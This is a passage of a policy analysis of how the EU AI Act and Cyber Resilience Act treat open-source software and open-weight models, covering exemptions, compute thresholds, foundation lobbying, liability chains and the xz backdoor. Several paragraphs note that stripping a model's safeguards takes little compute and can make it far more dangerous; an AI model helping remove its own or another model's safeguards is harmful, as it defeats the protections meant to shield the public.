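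A ban on using a model to design weapons would very likely pass this test, but Meta's ban on training other AI systems would not, because it protects Meta's business. The licence of BLOOM, a multilingual research model, is a closer case because it prohibits a range of uses, including giving medical advice. Bad medical advice can cause serious harm, but a complete ban also excludes hospitals that have tested the model carefully. If the Commission accepted all of BLOOM's restrictions, the model would be open source under the AI Act but not under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

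### Paid support and other income

The guidelines interpret recital 103, which denies the exemptions to monetised models, more narrowly than its wording suggests. Paid support disqualifies a model only if users must buy it to get access or if the model would not work without it. Providers can sell optional support, premium versions and extensions without losing the exemptions, as long as the basic model remains free to use.

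A charity that gives a model away and sells optional help with installing it can therefore keep its exemption. The Commission's 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act similarly allows optional paid support for free software.

A provider monetises a model if it offers the model free to universities but charges companies, or if it hosts the model only on its own website and shows visitors paid advertisements. Requiring users to hand over personal data also counts as monetisation, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. The Commission does not count transactions between microenterprises, the smallest category of business in EU law, as monetisation.

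The guidelines' section on the exemptions has no procedure for confirming that a model qualifies. Providers judge this themselves, and the Commission may disagree later. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of the Mozilla project, proposes that a body such as the AI Office make sure systems claiming an exemption meet published criteria. That would discourage false claims, though small projects would need a quick and free procedure.

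### Small models, snapshots and volunteer groups

The rules for general-purpose models cover only models that can do many kinds of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission looks for training compute above 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. The test can be wrong in either direction. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations is outside the rules if it can do nothing else.

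The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after concluding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

The change helps groups such as EleutherAI. The largest of the 16 models in the campaigners' 2023 letter has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, training it took about 2 × 10^22 operations, which is above the proposed threshold but below the final one. BLOOM, at roughly 4 × 10^23, is still above the final threshold.

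Under the guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as a single model, which settles the campaigners' worry that every published training snapshot might count separately.

A repository host does not become the provider of a model just because someone else uploads it there. When several people or organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the group itself. Unlike a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act, which must be a legal person, a provider can be an individual. The coordinator of a volunteer project may therefore have to write a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

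This applies only if the group supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. The guidelines list uploading to a public repository as a way of placing a model on the market, but refer to the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules for the general test. Whether a volunteer's free upload is commercial still depends on the case.

### A worked example with compute figures

Training a language model with 70 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^24 operations. That is above 10^23, so it counts as a general-purpose model, but below 10^25, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. A developer that publishes this model under the Apache licence, along with the information the Act requires, needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary but can skip the technical documentation.

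A second company then trains the model further, adding 10^24 operations to the original 5 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The second company used 20 percent, so it does not become a provider.

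| Compute added by the second company | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 20 percent of the original | Not a provider |
| 2 × 10^24 | 40 percent of the original | Provider, but only for the modification |
| 6 × 10^24 | 120 percent of the original; total 1.1 × 10^25 | Provider of a model with presumed systemic risk |
| 10^24, original compute unknown | 30 times the substitute threshold | Provider |

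If the second company used 2 × 10^24 operations, it would need a copyright policy and a summary only for the data it added. If it used 6 × 10^24, it would also have to count the compute used to train the weights it started from, which would bring the total above 10^25. It would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it would cross that threshold, and it could not use the open-source exemptions.

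The last row covers a modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. The Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22, or at a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. Under the lower threshold, the same work that left the company free of duties now makes it a provider. This could easily happen with open models, because their providers can qualify for the exemptions without publishing their compute or number of training tokens.

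Most people who adapt models will stay far below these figures. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on a further billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, roughly one-eightieth of the lower substitute threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The one-third test applies to each modifier separately. If a model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, six companies could each add 10^24 to the previous company's version. The final model would have taken 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but no company would have passed the one-third mark. The Commission could still find under its general test that one of them had changed the model significantly, but it would have to decide which one.

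Compute is also a poor measure of the removal of safeguards, which takes very little computation but can make a powerful model much more dangerous. Someone who removes them would stay below the one-third compute threshold but arguably still be covered by the general test. The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the basis that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of larger modifications. This implies that the provider should anticipate the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards, when it assesses the risks of publishing the weights.

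### Open-weight models of 2026

The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported. Its classification under the Act depends on how many parameters are active for each token and how many tokens it was trained on, or on Mistral's own compute estimate. A dense model uses every parameter for each token, and one of this size would reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 1.7 trillion training tokens. Many large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a small share of the parameters for each token. With 40 billion active parameters, a model would reach the threshold only after about 42 trillion tokens.

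Design can keep a very large model below the systemic-risk threshold. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2, an earlier Chinese model released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. This gives about 3 × 10^24 operations for the main training run, less than a third of the threshold.

The Kimi K2 licence adds one condition to the MIT licence. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the model's name. The guidelines disqualify licences with restrictions that depend on the number of users, but allow terms that ensure attribution. The condition is probably acceptable as attribution, since it requires neither payment nor permission.

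Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is much more capable than Kimi K2, and its training compute cannot be reliably estimated from K2's figures. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models. If its training exceeded 10^25 operations, Moonshot could argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones and so should not count as having systemic risk. Moonshot would have to prove this, and a three-month gap would be a weak argument. If its training stayed below the threshold, the Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities.

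The counting rules make such a designation more important. When a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count toward the new model's total. A distilled model can therefore be highly capable and still fall well below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

The classification would affect the two companies differently. Mistral is based in the EU and needs no representative there. If Kimi K3.1 Pro qualified for the exemptions, Moonshot would not need one either, and the Commission would have to deal directly with a company in China. This could become common, because Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to mid-2026, according to *Europe and Open Source AI*.

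### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of new general-purpose models have had to comply with the AI Act since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers of these older models do not have to retrain them if doing so is impossible for actions already taken or would be disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify any such case.

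The Commission can now demand information, test models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source stewards from fines, but the AI Act has no equivalent exemption, so a non-profit that publishes a model commercially could in principle be fined. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model. Recalling an open model would stop the official downloads but not remove the copies people already have.

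Providers that do not sign the Code must explain how else they comply and can expect more requests for information. Only the Code's copyright chapter is relevant to an open model that qualifies for the exemptions, so a small project with such a model has a fairly short text to read before deciding whether to sign.

### The 2026 omnibus and the transparency guidelines

The EU amended the AI Act through the AI omnibus, which the Council approved on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The omnibus affects open-source developers mainly in areas that their exemption does not cover.

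The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover prohibited practices, and the omnibus added a new prohibition. From December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, including systems released under an open licence. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "nudification" apps as an example.

The omnibus gives developers of high-risk systems more time. The deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems that are safety components of regulated products. Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only bought time. For open source, it remains unresolved whether a research group must sign an information agreement with a start-up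 that builds a recruitment tool on its free model, but the delay makes this unlikely to matter before December 2027.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video, including open-source systems, to mark the output as artificial in a way that machines can detect. The omnibus also gave providers of systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. A developer who publishes a free image generator can build in a marking function, but users can delete it from their copies.

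The Commission consulted on draft guidelines on Article 50 until 3 June 2026. The Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, which the Eclipse Foundation had set up to deal with the Cyber Resilience Act, prepared a response. O'Riordan (2026), in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*, invited contributions on 20 May, with a deadline of 24 May. A steering committee was to approve the final draft on 28 May, for submission on 3 June.

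O'Riordan, the foundation's director of European policy, wrote that there was no time for a dedicated call. Two people sent written input and others commented during the group's regular calls. O'Riordan had warned that the group might miss the deadline if too few people contributed or if they disagreed completely, but he hoped the discussion would still help members who wanted to respond individually.

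## Whom the foundations represent and how much their lobbying changed

The Eclipse Foundation's regulatory working group has 63 members, including more than 20 foundations and companies such as Microsoft and Google. Most open-source projects have no foundation or company behind them, yet the 2023 campaigners wrote to legislators in the name of the open-source community.

### Members and money

Companies pay for much of the foundations' work. Milinkovich's *A message from the Executive Director* gives figures for Eclipse, and the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) and the Apache Software Foundation's *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026) cover the other two large foundations. LobbyFacts' *OpenForum Europe AISBL* reproduces that think tank's entry in the EU Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their staff and spending.

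| Organisation | Members | Yearly income | Main sources of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | Companies and other organisations | $311.3 million (2025 forecast) | Memberships and donations, 43 percent; project services, 27 percent |
| Eclipse Foundation | 304 organisations | €15.4 million (2025) | Working groups and membership, 65 percent of the 2026 budget |
| Apache Software Foundation | 1,188 individuals | $3.9 million (year to April 2026) | Sponsorship, 49 percent; donations, 45 percent |
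| OpenForum Europe | Individuals only | €370,573 (2021) | EU grants and other sources |

The Linux Foundation's report lists 18 of its 23 directors with a company name, and the companies include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eclipse's 15 strategic members include Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, but also Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and public bodies such as the European Space Agency.

Only individuals can be members of Apache, and they elect the board, so a sponsor cannot buy a vote. Apache's money still comes mostly from companies. Sponsorship made up 88 percent of its income in the previous year, and most of the latest year's donations appear to come from a $1.5 million gift by the AI company Anthropic.

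GitHub, the most active company in both campaigns, belongs to Microsoft. According to the Bundestag's *GitHub Germany GmbH* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, GitHub talks to members of parliament and ministries about rules for open-source software and open-source AI. GitHub declared no spending and no staff time for 2024. Two of its managing directors also appear in Microsoft's entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), where Microsoft declares spending of about €1.66 million for the year to June 2025. GitHub's declared zero is therefore a poor measure of what its advocacy costs.

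The EU register has a similar gap. Since September 2021, organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have not had to declare a lobbying budget. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech now edges out Big Energy in EU lobbying* (2022) counted at least 380 registrants that used this exemption, including trade associations and law firms. OpenForum Europe declares 11 lobbyists, equivalent to 9.75 full-time posts, but no lobbying costs. Its 2021 budget would cover only about €38,000 per post before rent or events, so the budget and staffing figures may be from different years.

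By comparison, Microsoft declared between €7 million and €8 million in lobbying costs for the year to June 2024, according to LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation*. It paid at least €1.3 million of this to five consultancies, more than three times OpenForum Europe's whole budget in 2021. Microsoft's total covers every EU subject it follows, from taxation to energy, so it does not show how much the company spent on open source. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) warns that the register is full of inaccurate data and that too few staff check it.

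### Do they speak for volunteers?

CNLL's *European open source strategy* (2026), a statement by the French association of open-source companies, describes the foundations as dominated by funding from American and Chinese technology giants. That description roughly fits the Linux Foundation's board, where ten of the 18 company directors come from American or Chinese firms. It fits Eclipse less well, since only five of its 15 strategic members are American or Chinese, though Eclipse does not publish what each member pays. CNLL has its own interest in the matter, because it fears that public buyers will favour software with "open governance", which would help foundations at the expense of its members.

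Company funding does not settle whose interests the foundations served. Their central demand in the Cyber Resilience Act dispute was that manufacturers should carry the duties, though many of their largest funders are manufacturers. Volunteers gained from this, but companies also benefit when the components they use stay free and the developers have no reason to withdraw them, so the two groups wanted the same result for different reasons.

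The interests of foundations and volunteer projects overlapped less in the dispute over Parliament's draft of July 2023. The draft's test of company control posed little risk to projects run entirely by volunteers but threatened many foundation projects. Its rule on recurring company donations threatened both.

The number of maintainers who belong to a foundation is hard to determine, and the totals from Apache and Eclipse don't show what share of all maintainers belong to one. Apache added its 10,000th committer, a contributor with the right to change a project's code, in December 2025, and Eclipse has 2,170 committers. Both totals include people whose employers pay them to contribute, and Apache's includes committers since 1999.

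A foundation can argue well for people who are not its members, but it has no mandate from them. Debian came closer to having a mandate, because its developers voted on their public statement about the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive.

### Requests and results

The campaigners put their main requests in writing, so it is possible to compare them with the laws that legislators adopted.

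| Request | Who made it | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber Resilience Act** | | | |
| Keep the CE mark away from people who do not profit | Open Source Initiative | Unmonetised software needs no CE mark, and stewards may not affix one | Met |
| Do not treat a project as commercial because company employees control it | GitHub | Authorities must ignore the circumstances of development | Met |
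| Let projects keep old versions online | NLnet Labs | Public archives are allowed, with a warning to users | Met |
| Never treat paid support as commercial | GitHub and four website projects | Support is not a sign of commercial activity if the price only covers costs | Partly met |
| Spare open-source developers external audits | NLnet Labs | Self-assessment for "important" products but not "critical" ones | Partly met |
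| Do not spread knowledge of unpatched flaws | GitHub | The 24-hour warning remains, but authorities can delay sharing it | Partly met |
| Put the exemption in a binding article | Open Source Initiative, GitHub | The rule on monetisation is in a recital | Refused |
| Replace the term "commercial" | Open Source Initiative | The term remains | Refused |
| **AI Act** | | | |
| Reserve the heaviest duties for some foundation models | The six AI campaigners | Two tiers of duties | Met |
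| Extend the open-source exemption to foundation models | The April 2023 letter | Relief from documentation, except for models with systemic risk | Partly met |
| No duties for publishing in open repositories | The six AI campaigners | Publishing is not monetisation, but can place a model on the market | Partly met |
| Define "AI component" | The six AI campaigners | A list of examples in a recital | Partly met |
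| An AI Office that works with open-source developers | The six AI campaigners | An office exists, but open source has no reserved seat on the advisory forum | Partly met |
| Allow limited real-world testing in research | The six AI campaigners | Still outside the research exemption | Refused |

Legislators met four of these 14 requests, partly met seven and refused three. These totals give a small drafting point the same weight as the CE mark, so the pattern matters more than the count. In the Cyber Resilience Act, legislators moved duties away from people who earn nothing but kept the concepts they use in all product law. The campaigners did not request the most distinctive result, the steward role, in their published letters and submissions.

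### Other explanations for the results

Before the open letters began, the Commission's 2022 proposals for the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive already contained some of what the foundations wanted. Both excluded non-commercial open source. The Commission did this for its own reason, to protect the supply of free components to small companies.

In a July 2026 report by the British industry body OpenUK, Sachiko Muto, who chairs OpenForum Europe, traces the Commission's understanding of open source back to its first guidance around 2000 and to the code repositories it has run for years. She also credits the campaign over the Cyber Resilience Act, which she says taught both sides how to talk to each other. OpenForum Europe took part in that campaign, and OpenUK's sponsors include GitHub, Google and Microsoft.

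National governments also influenced the Cyber Resilience Act. By October 2023, when Milinkovich spoke to heise, the Council already had a text that the foundations could largely accept, and the remaining task was to make it prevail over Parliament's. Lobbying may still have had an effect, since the foundations had written to the Council in April and national officials were revising their text throughout that spring. The published drafts do not show how much of the text came from the officials' own views and how much from what lobbyists told them.

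Ordinary open models ended up with fewer duties under the AI Act than the campaigners had offered to accept, so the campaigners' requests do not explain the outcome well. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for much lighter rules to protect their own start-ups. Large companies were also lobbying. The digital industry declared spending €113 million on EU lobbying in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), though this figure covers all digital subjects.

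The best evidence of direct influence is the third draft of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which changed the clauses that the Open Source Initiative and others had objected to. Makers of closed models may also have asked for the change to acceptable use policies, but the copyright exception applied only to models under free and open-source licences, so it most likely came from the open-source groups.

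Lobbyists also have reasons to overstate their effect. Milinkovich reports that the Eclipse working group coordinated ten submissions to EU consultations and that official documents, including the guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, already reflect several of them, but he does not identify the passages. Working groups are the largest source of Eclipse's 2026 revenue, so the foundation needs to show results to the organisations that pay for them. CNLL similarly presents the Commission's planned network of public open-source offices as something it and its partners had sought since at least 2021.

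### The Open Source Initiative's scorecard

In June 2026 the Open Source Initiative compared the EU's new open-source strategy with 23 requests it had made in a consultation that February. It marked ten as "fixed", six as "partial", one as "fixed partially" and six as "not fixed". The requests marked "not fixed" include a permanent expert group with seats for foundations and individual developers, a promise not to require projects to identify their contributors, and tax relief for companies that contribute code.

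The Initiative chose the requests, graded the answers and has an interest in showing that its work is effective. It also published notes on each answer, and for four of the ten "fixed" requests these describe a significant gap or an outcome that is still open. For example, the Initiative had asked for a legal route that would make it easier to set up foundations across the EU, and the Commission offered a toolkit and a feasibility study. If those four count as partial, six "fixed" requests remain.

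One of the six is "public money, public code", the principle that software developed with public funds should be open source. The Initiative based its mark on the Commission's strategy, which endorses the principle. CNLL found no duty to publish anything in the accompanying bill, the Cloud and AI Development Act. Article 42 of the bill lets public bodies decide whether to release software, but those that do must use a repository connected to an EU catalogue. The two assessments are compatible because the first concerns a statement of policy and the second a proposed legal duty.

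CNLL also compared the final package with a draft that had circulated a few days earlier. Planned funding had risen from €1 billion to €2 billion of public and private money, while the wording on open source in public procurement had weakened.

"Fixed" also means only that the Commission has announced a measure. Muto is optimistic about the strategy but points out that it is not binding, and she expects negotiations over the bill to run well into 2027. She and Johan Linåker studied 16 digitally advanced countries for the Danish government and found that almost all had open-source policies, but that these had very different effects on what public bodies bought.

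Even where the Commission did what the Initiative wanted, that does not prove the Initiative influenced it. Some of the measures extended work already under way, such as the Commission's own code-sharing site. The consultation also drew more than 1,600 responses, many of which may have asked for the same things.

### The cost of taking part

The Open Source Initiative spent two years on standards work for the Cyber Resilience Act alone, and said it could not do the same for every new law. OpenForum Europe's staff were following seven EU subjects in 2022, including the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive.

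Apache spent $17,644 on government affairs in the year to April 2026, or 0.7 percent of its expenses. That excludes any volunteer time. Eclipse has more capacity, with about a tenth of its 96 staff in legal and public affairs. Few people specialise in this work, so the same people appear at different organisations. Ciarán O'Riordan, who organised Eclipse's response on the AI Act in 2026, held a European Parliament pass for OpenForum Europe in 2023 and early 2024.

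Access to the Commission is also uneven. LobbyFacts lists 221 meetings between Microsoft and senior Commission figures from late 2014 to early 2025, some of them duplicates. It lists six for OpenForum Europe up to April 2024, the last in February 2019, before the Commission had proposed either law. The lists leave out most meetings with lower-ranking officials, who do much of the drafting.

The time and money needed to take part affect who participates as well as how often. An engineer at Red Hat can attend a day-long standards meeting as part of the job, while a volunteer has to take a day off work. The Commission has promised money for open-source participation in standards, but the requests it did not grant include one for an expert group that would have given individual developers a permanent seat.

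## How the two laws divide safety duties along a chain of developers

The open-source campaigners wanted legislators to leave safety duties with companies that build products, not with people who publish free software and models. That works only if those companies can prevent harm themselves or pay somebody who can.

### The two chains side by side

The table follows a program and an AI model from their makers to their users. In the AI Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, such as an employer that screens job applicants with one.

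| Link in the chain | Harm it can prevent | Earns money from the work? | Can an authority find it? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | | | | |
| Volunteer | Flaws in the original code | Seldom | Often not, if the person uses a pseudonym | None |
| Foundation | Attacks on build servers, careless releases | Fees and donations, but no sales of the software | Yes | Security policy, cooperation, some reporting; no fines |
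| Product maker | Poor choice of components, missing updates | Yes | Usually, directly or through an importer | Full duties, with fines |
| User | Delay in installing updates | Not from the software | Usually | None under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| **AI** | | | | |
| Model developer | Dangerous abilities, faults from training data | Sometimes, often through other services | Companies yes, loose groups often not | Copyright policy and data summary; risk duties for the most powerful models |
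| Hosting site | Further downloads from its own pages | Often | Yes | None under the AI Act for hosting alone |
| Fine-tuner | Faults that its own changes introduce | Sometimes | Often not | None unless the change is significant |
| Deployer | Unsuitable uses, lack of human checks | Often | Usually | Oversight and monitoring of high-risk systems |

In the software chain, the product maker has nearly all the duties. It earns money, is fairly easy to find and can hire testers. The AI chain often includes a similar party, because a company that builds a model into an application for others is the provider of that system. As inno3 explains, Article 25 of the AI Act also treats a company as the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a hospital would become a provider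 if it began using a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency patients.

A fine-tuner who removes a model's safeguards can do great harm. That person may earn nothing, publish anonymously and use far less computing power than the level at which the Commission normally expects a provider's duties to begin. The hosting site can take the altered model down, but the AI Act does not require it to. The EU's Digital Services Act does require hosting services to handle reports of illegal content.

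### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for them. That party then has a reason to take a €100 precaution that prevents €1,000 of expected damage. If the precaution costs €5,000, it is cheaper to let the accident happen and compensate the victim.

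Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied similar reasoning to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), using the example of disputed cash machine withdrawals. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered less fraud, because they had a stronger reason to spend the money well.

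Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022) influenced early ideas for the Cyber Resilience Act. Four months before the Commission's proposal, their paper *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* called for a law that covered as much as possible. They pointed out that when a vendor stops maintaining a hospital's devices to save money, the hospital bears the risk that attackers will use them to reach other systems. They also wanted national authorities, rather than private assessors, to check products. They deliberately left innovation and business concerns to others, so they did not consider how such duties would affect an unpaid maintainer.

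Suppose 1,000 companies use the same free library. People who know the code could review it thoroughly for €40,000, while separate reviews by each company would cost €10,000 apiece, or €10 million in total. By this measure the maintainer is the cheapest avoider, but the maintainer does not have €40,000 and can escape any duty by ceasing to publish. A legal duty would then produce no review and might also lead the maintainer to withdraw the library.

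Calabresi suggested that when it is unclear who can avoid an accident most cheaply, the party that can most easily pay others to prevent it should bear the cost. Manufacturers fit that description because they have revenue and know which components they use. If all 1,000 manufacturers split the cost of one review, each would pay €40, but each can wait for the others to pay.

Bert Hubert's proposed industry coalitions could solve this, but he noted in *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem* that the EU would have to assure companies that such cooperation did not breach competition rules. A foundation can also make it easier to pool money. The Cyber Resilience Act indirectly encourages pooling because every manufacturer must check its components, but companies decide whether to pay for shared work.

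For AI, who can most easily prevent a harm depends on the harm. If a recruitment tool unfairly rejects older applicants, the company that built the tool can test it on realistic applications, while the developer of the underlying model cannot test the model for every job in every country. But if the model reproduces private data from its training material, every application built on it may have the same fault, and the model's developer can deal with it once.

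Deliberate misuse is different because the person at the end of the chain wants the harm. Removing safeguards takes little computation, so an attacker can do it even when the safeguards were expensive to develop. Only the parties further up the chain have both the means and a reason to prevent misuse.

### Duties for those who earn the money

The foundations argued mainly from fairness. Hubert compared software with physical goods, whose makers pay for their parts. He wrote that if companies get software parts for free, somebody should still pay for the security work, and the companies have the budget.

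The argument also has a practical basis. A participant in a discussion on the Eclipse Foundation's website pointed out that if a manufacturer has no dealings with a project whose code it uses, the manufacturer or its insurer must in effect assume that the company took a private copy on a certain day and must now maintain that copy itself.

Calabresi also wanted accident law to spread the cost of accidents that still happen and to be cheap to run. Companies with customers help with both aims because they can add the cost of security to their prices, and authorities can enforce the rules more easily against a company that stands to lose sales. Pursuing thousands of volunteers around the world would be expensive and bring in very little money.

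In its article on the three EU laws that affect open source, inno3 asks whether it is fair for companies that contribute heavily to shared software to face the same rules as very large companies that only reuse it. It fears that companies will stop contributing because active work on a project increases their legal exposure. The Cyber Resilience Act's exemption for outside contributors largely addresses this concern. It is more serious for a small company that publishes its own program and sells an edition of it, because that company has a manufacturer's duties for the paid edition while larger rivals can reuse the free one.

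Large technology companies also wanted duties placed further down the chain, although they earn plenty of money. Kazeeva cites Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that they lobbied in 2022 to put responsibility for general-purpose AI on "downstream deployers". In September 2023, Meta asked legislators to extend the open-source exemption to foundation models and to regulate these models only when they met the high-risk threshold. Kazeeva sees this approach reflected in the final law, but the resemblance is limited because the Act's systemic-risk duties depend on a model's capabilities, with training compute as a proxy, rather than on whether someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

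Moving duties downstream protects volunteers, who cannot pay to meet them, but it would have shifted Meta's duties to customers with fewer resources and less knowledge of the model. The argument based on earnings therefore supports an exemption for EleutherAI much better than one for Meta, even if both publish their weights.

### The xz backdoor

The strongest objection to leaving duties with product makers is that some attacks happen in the original project, where product makers may not see them. In 2024 one such attack nearly gave an attacker access to many Linux computers.

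The attacker went through xz Utils, a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements to its maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022 other accounts, probably belonging to the same operation, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to let someone else help run the project. Collin replied that it was an unpaid hobby. Tan eventually gained permission to publish releases and in February 2024 issued one that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a system.

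Tan had hidden the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public code repository, so people reading the repository would not have found it. On some systems, the code interfered with the program administrators use to log in remotely and would have let whoever held a secret key run commands.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The backdoor had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most servers run. Distributors returned to older versions of xz within days.

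Even if the Cyber Resilience Act had been in force, its rules would have done little to prevent the attack. Collin earned nothing from xz and would have had no duties. The project had no foundation behind it, so it would probably have had no steward. A manufacturer that followed the checks the Act suggests would have found regular updates and no entry for the backdoor in any vulnerability database. Further tests might have exposed it, but few companies would test a compression tool for a change in login times.

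The law would have been more useful once the backdoor was public. A manufacturer that had shipped the affected version would probably have had to report a severe incident within 24 hours. It could also have used its list of components to quickly identify which products to check.

This does not show that a duty on Collin would have helped. The attacker exploited Collin's lack of time, and the threat of legal penalties would have given Collin another reason to accept a stranger's help. The foundations can also point out that Freund, a company employee, found the backdoor downstream, but he found it by chance and had no duty to look, so his discovery is weak evidence that downstream checks are enough.

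Paid help for the original project would have been better protection. A second trusted maintainer could have relieved Collin, and a foundation that built releases on its own servers from the public code would have left out Tan's activating script. Article 24 does not require stewards to provide such help or build releases this way. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, doubt that authorities have enough of a deterrent when stewards are exempt from fines. They add that foundations may struggle to report attacks because they help develop software but seldom run it for users, and so may lack evidence that anyone has exploited a flaw.

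### Why released weights are harder to correct

Linux distributors could undo the damage from the xz backdoor because their users wanted it gone. But when a developer publishes a safer version of an AI model, people who want the unsafe version can keep using it without asking permission or contacting the developer again.

Withdrawing training data does not correct earlier models either. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had trained versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. LAION withdrew the collection and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version, but this did not change the generators that people had already downloaded.

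The EU may also have little influence over the developer. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that foreign companies usually follow EU rules because they want to sell in Europe, but that a developer that gives its model away may have no European revenue to lose. He compares this with Clearview AI, a US facial-recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five EU regulators. He expects similar difficulties with Chinese open models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

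His comparison is least convincing for developers that also sell access to their models or want European companies to build on them. The Commission can put pressure on such developers, and EU law also covers the European companies that use their models. Cerqueira Da Costa adds that regulators cannot verify what providers declare. That is often true of training data, but anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so regulators need less help from its developer than from the developer of a closed model.

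Defenders of open weights question how much risk the weights add. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Mitchell Baker cites a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which concluded that the evidence of added risk did not justify restricting open weights.

The US review dates from 2024, however, and models have become much more capable since. Baker herself says Britain's National Health Service made its code repositories private by default in 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model could find software flaws. Days later, the British government's digital service advised public bodies to keep code open. Baker wants the EU to pay for open-source projects to use such tools before release. If this works, finding flaws upstream will become easier, which strengthens the case for shared reviews of software, but it will not help anyone recall a model that can find flaws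 for attackers.

A developer can lower the risk by first offering a model through its own servers and publishing the weights only after months of testing and real use. The developer and its users lose time by waiting, but the developer can change its decision until it publishes the weights. The AI Act does not require this delay, but it does require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, whether or not they earn money from the models. These duties are therefore based more on preventing harm than on earnings.

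### Why only the software law has stewards

Negotiators agreed the Cyber Resilience Act on 30 November 2023 and the AI Act nine days later, but only the Cyber Resilience Act has a role between volunteer and manufacturer, called the steward. Rybczynska describes the steward as a new actor that does not fit neatly among manufacturers and distributors. The AI Act has providers, importers, distributors and deployers, but no role for those who support a model that others have made.

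Neither law explains the difference, but a likely reason is that software already had foundations with staff, servers and rules for reporting flaws, so legislators could attach duties to work the foundations were doing anyway. Few of the groups that campaigned on the AI Act played a similar role for open AI models.

A steward is also more useful where work continues after release. A foundation can receive a report about a flawed library, pass it to the developers and publish a repaired version that most users will install. For an open model, it could publish warnings and new versions, but it could not force people misusing the old one to switch.

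The AI Act had less need than the Cyber Resilience Act for a middle category such as the steward. It uses training compute to separate the most powerful models from the rest, and authorities can apply that threshold regardless of whether a foundation or a company runs the project. Providers of ordinary open models already have few duties, so a steward would have had little to take over.

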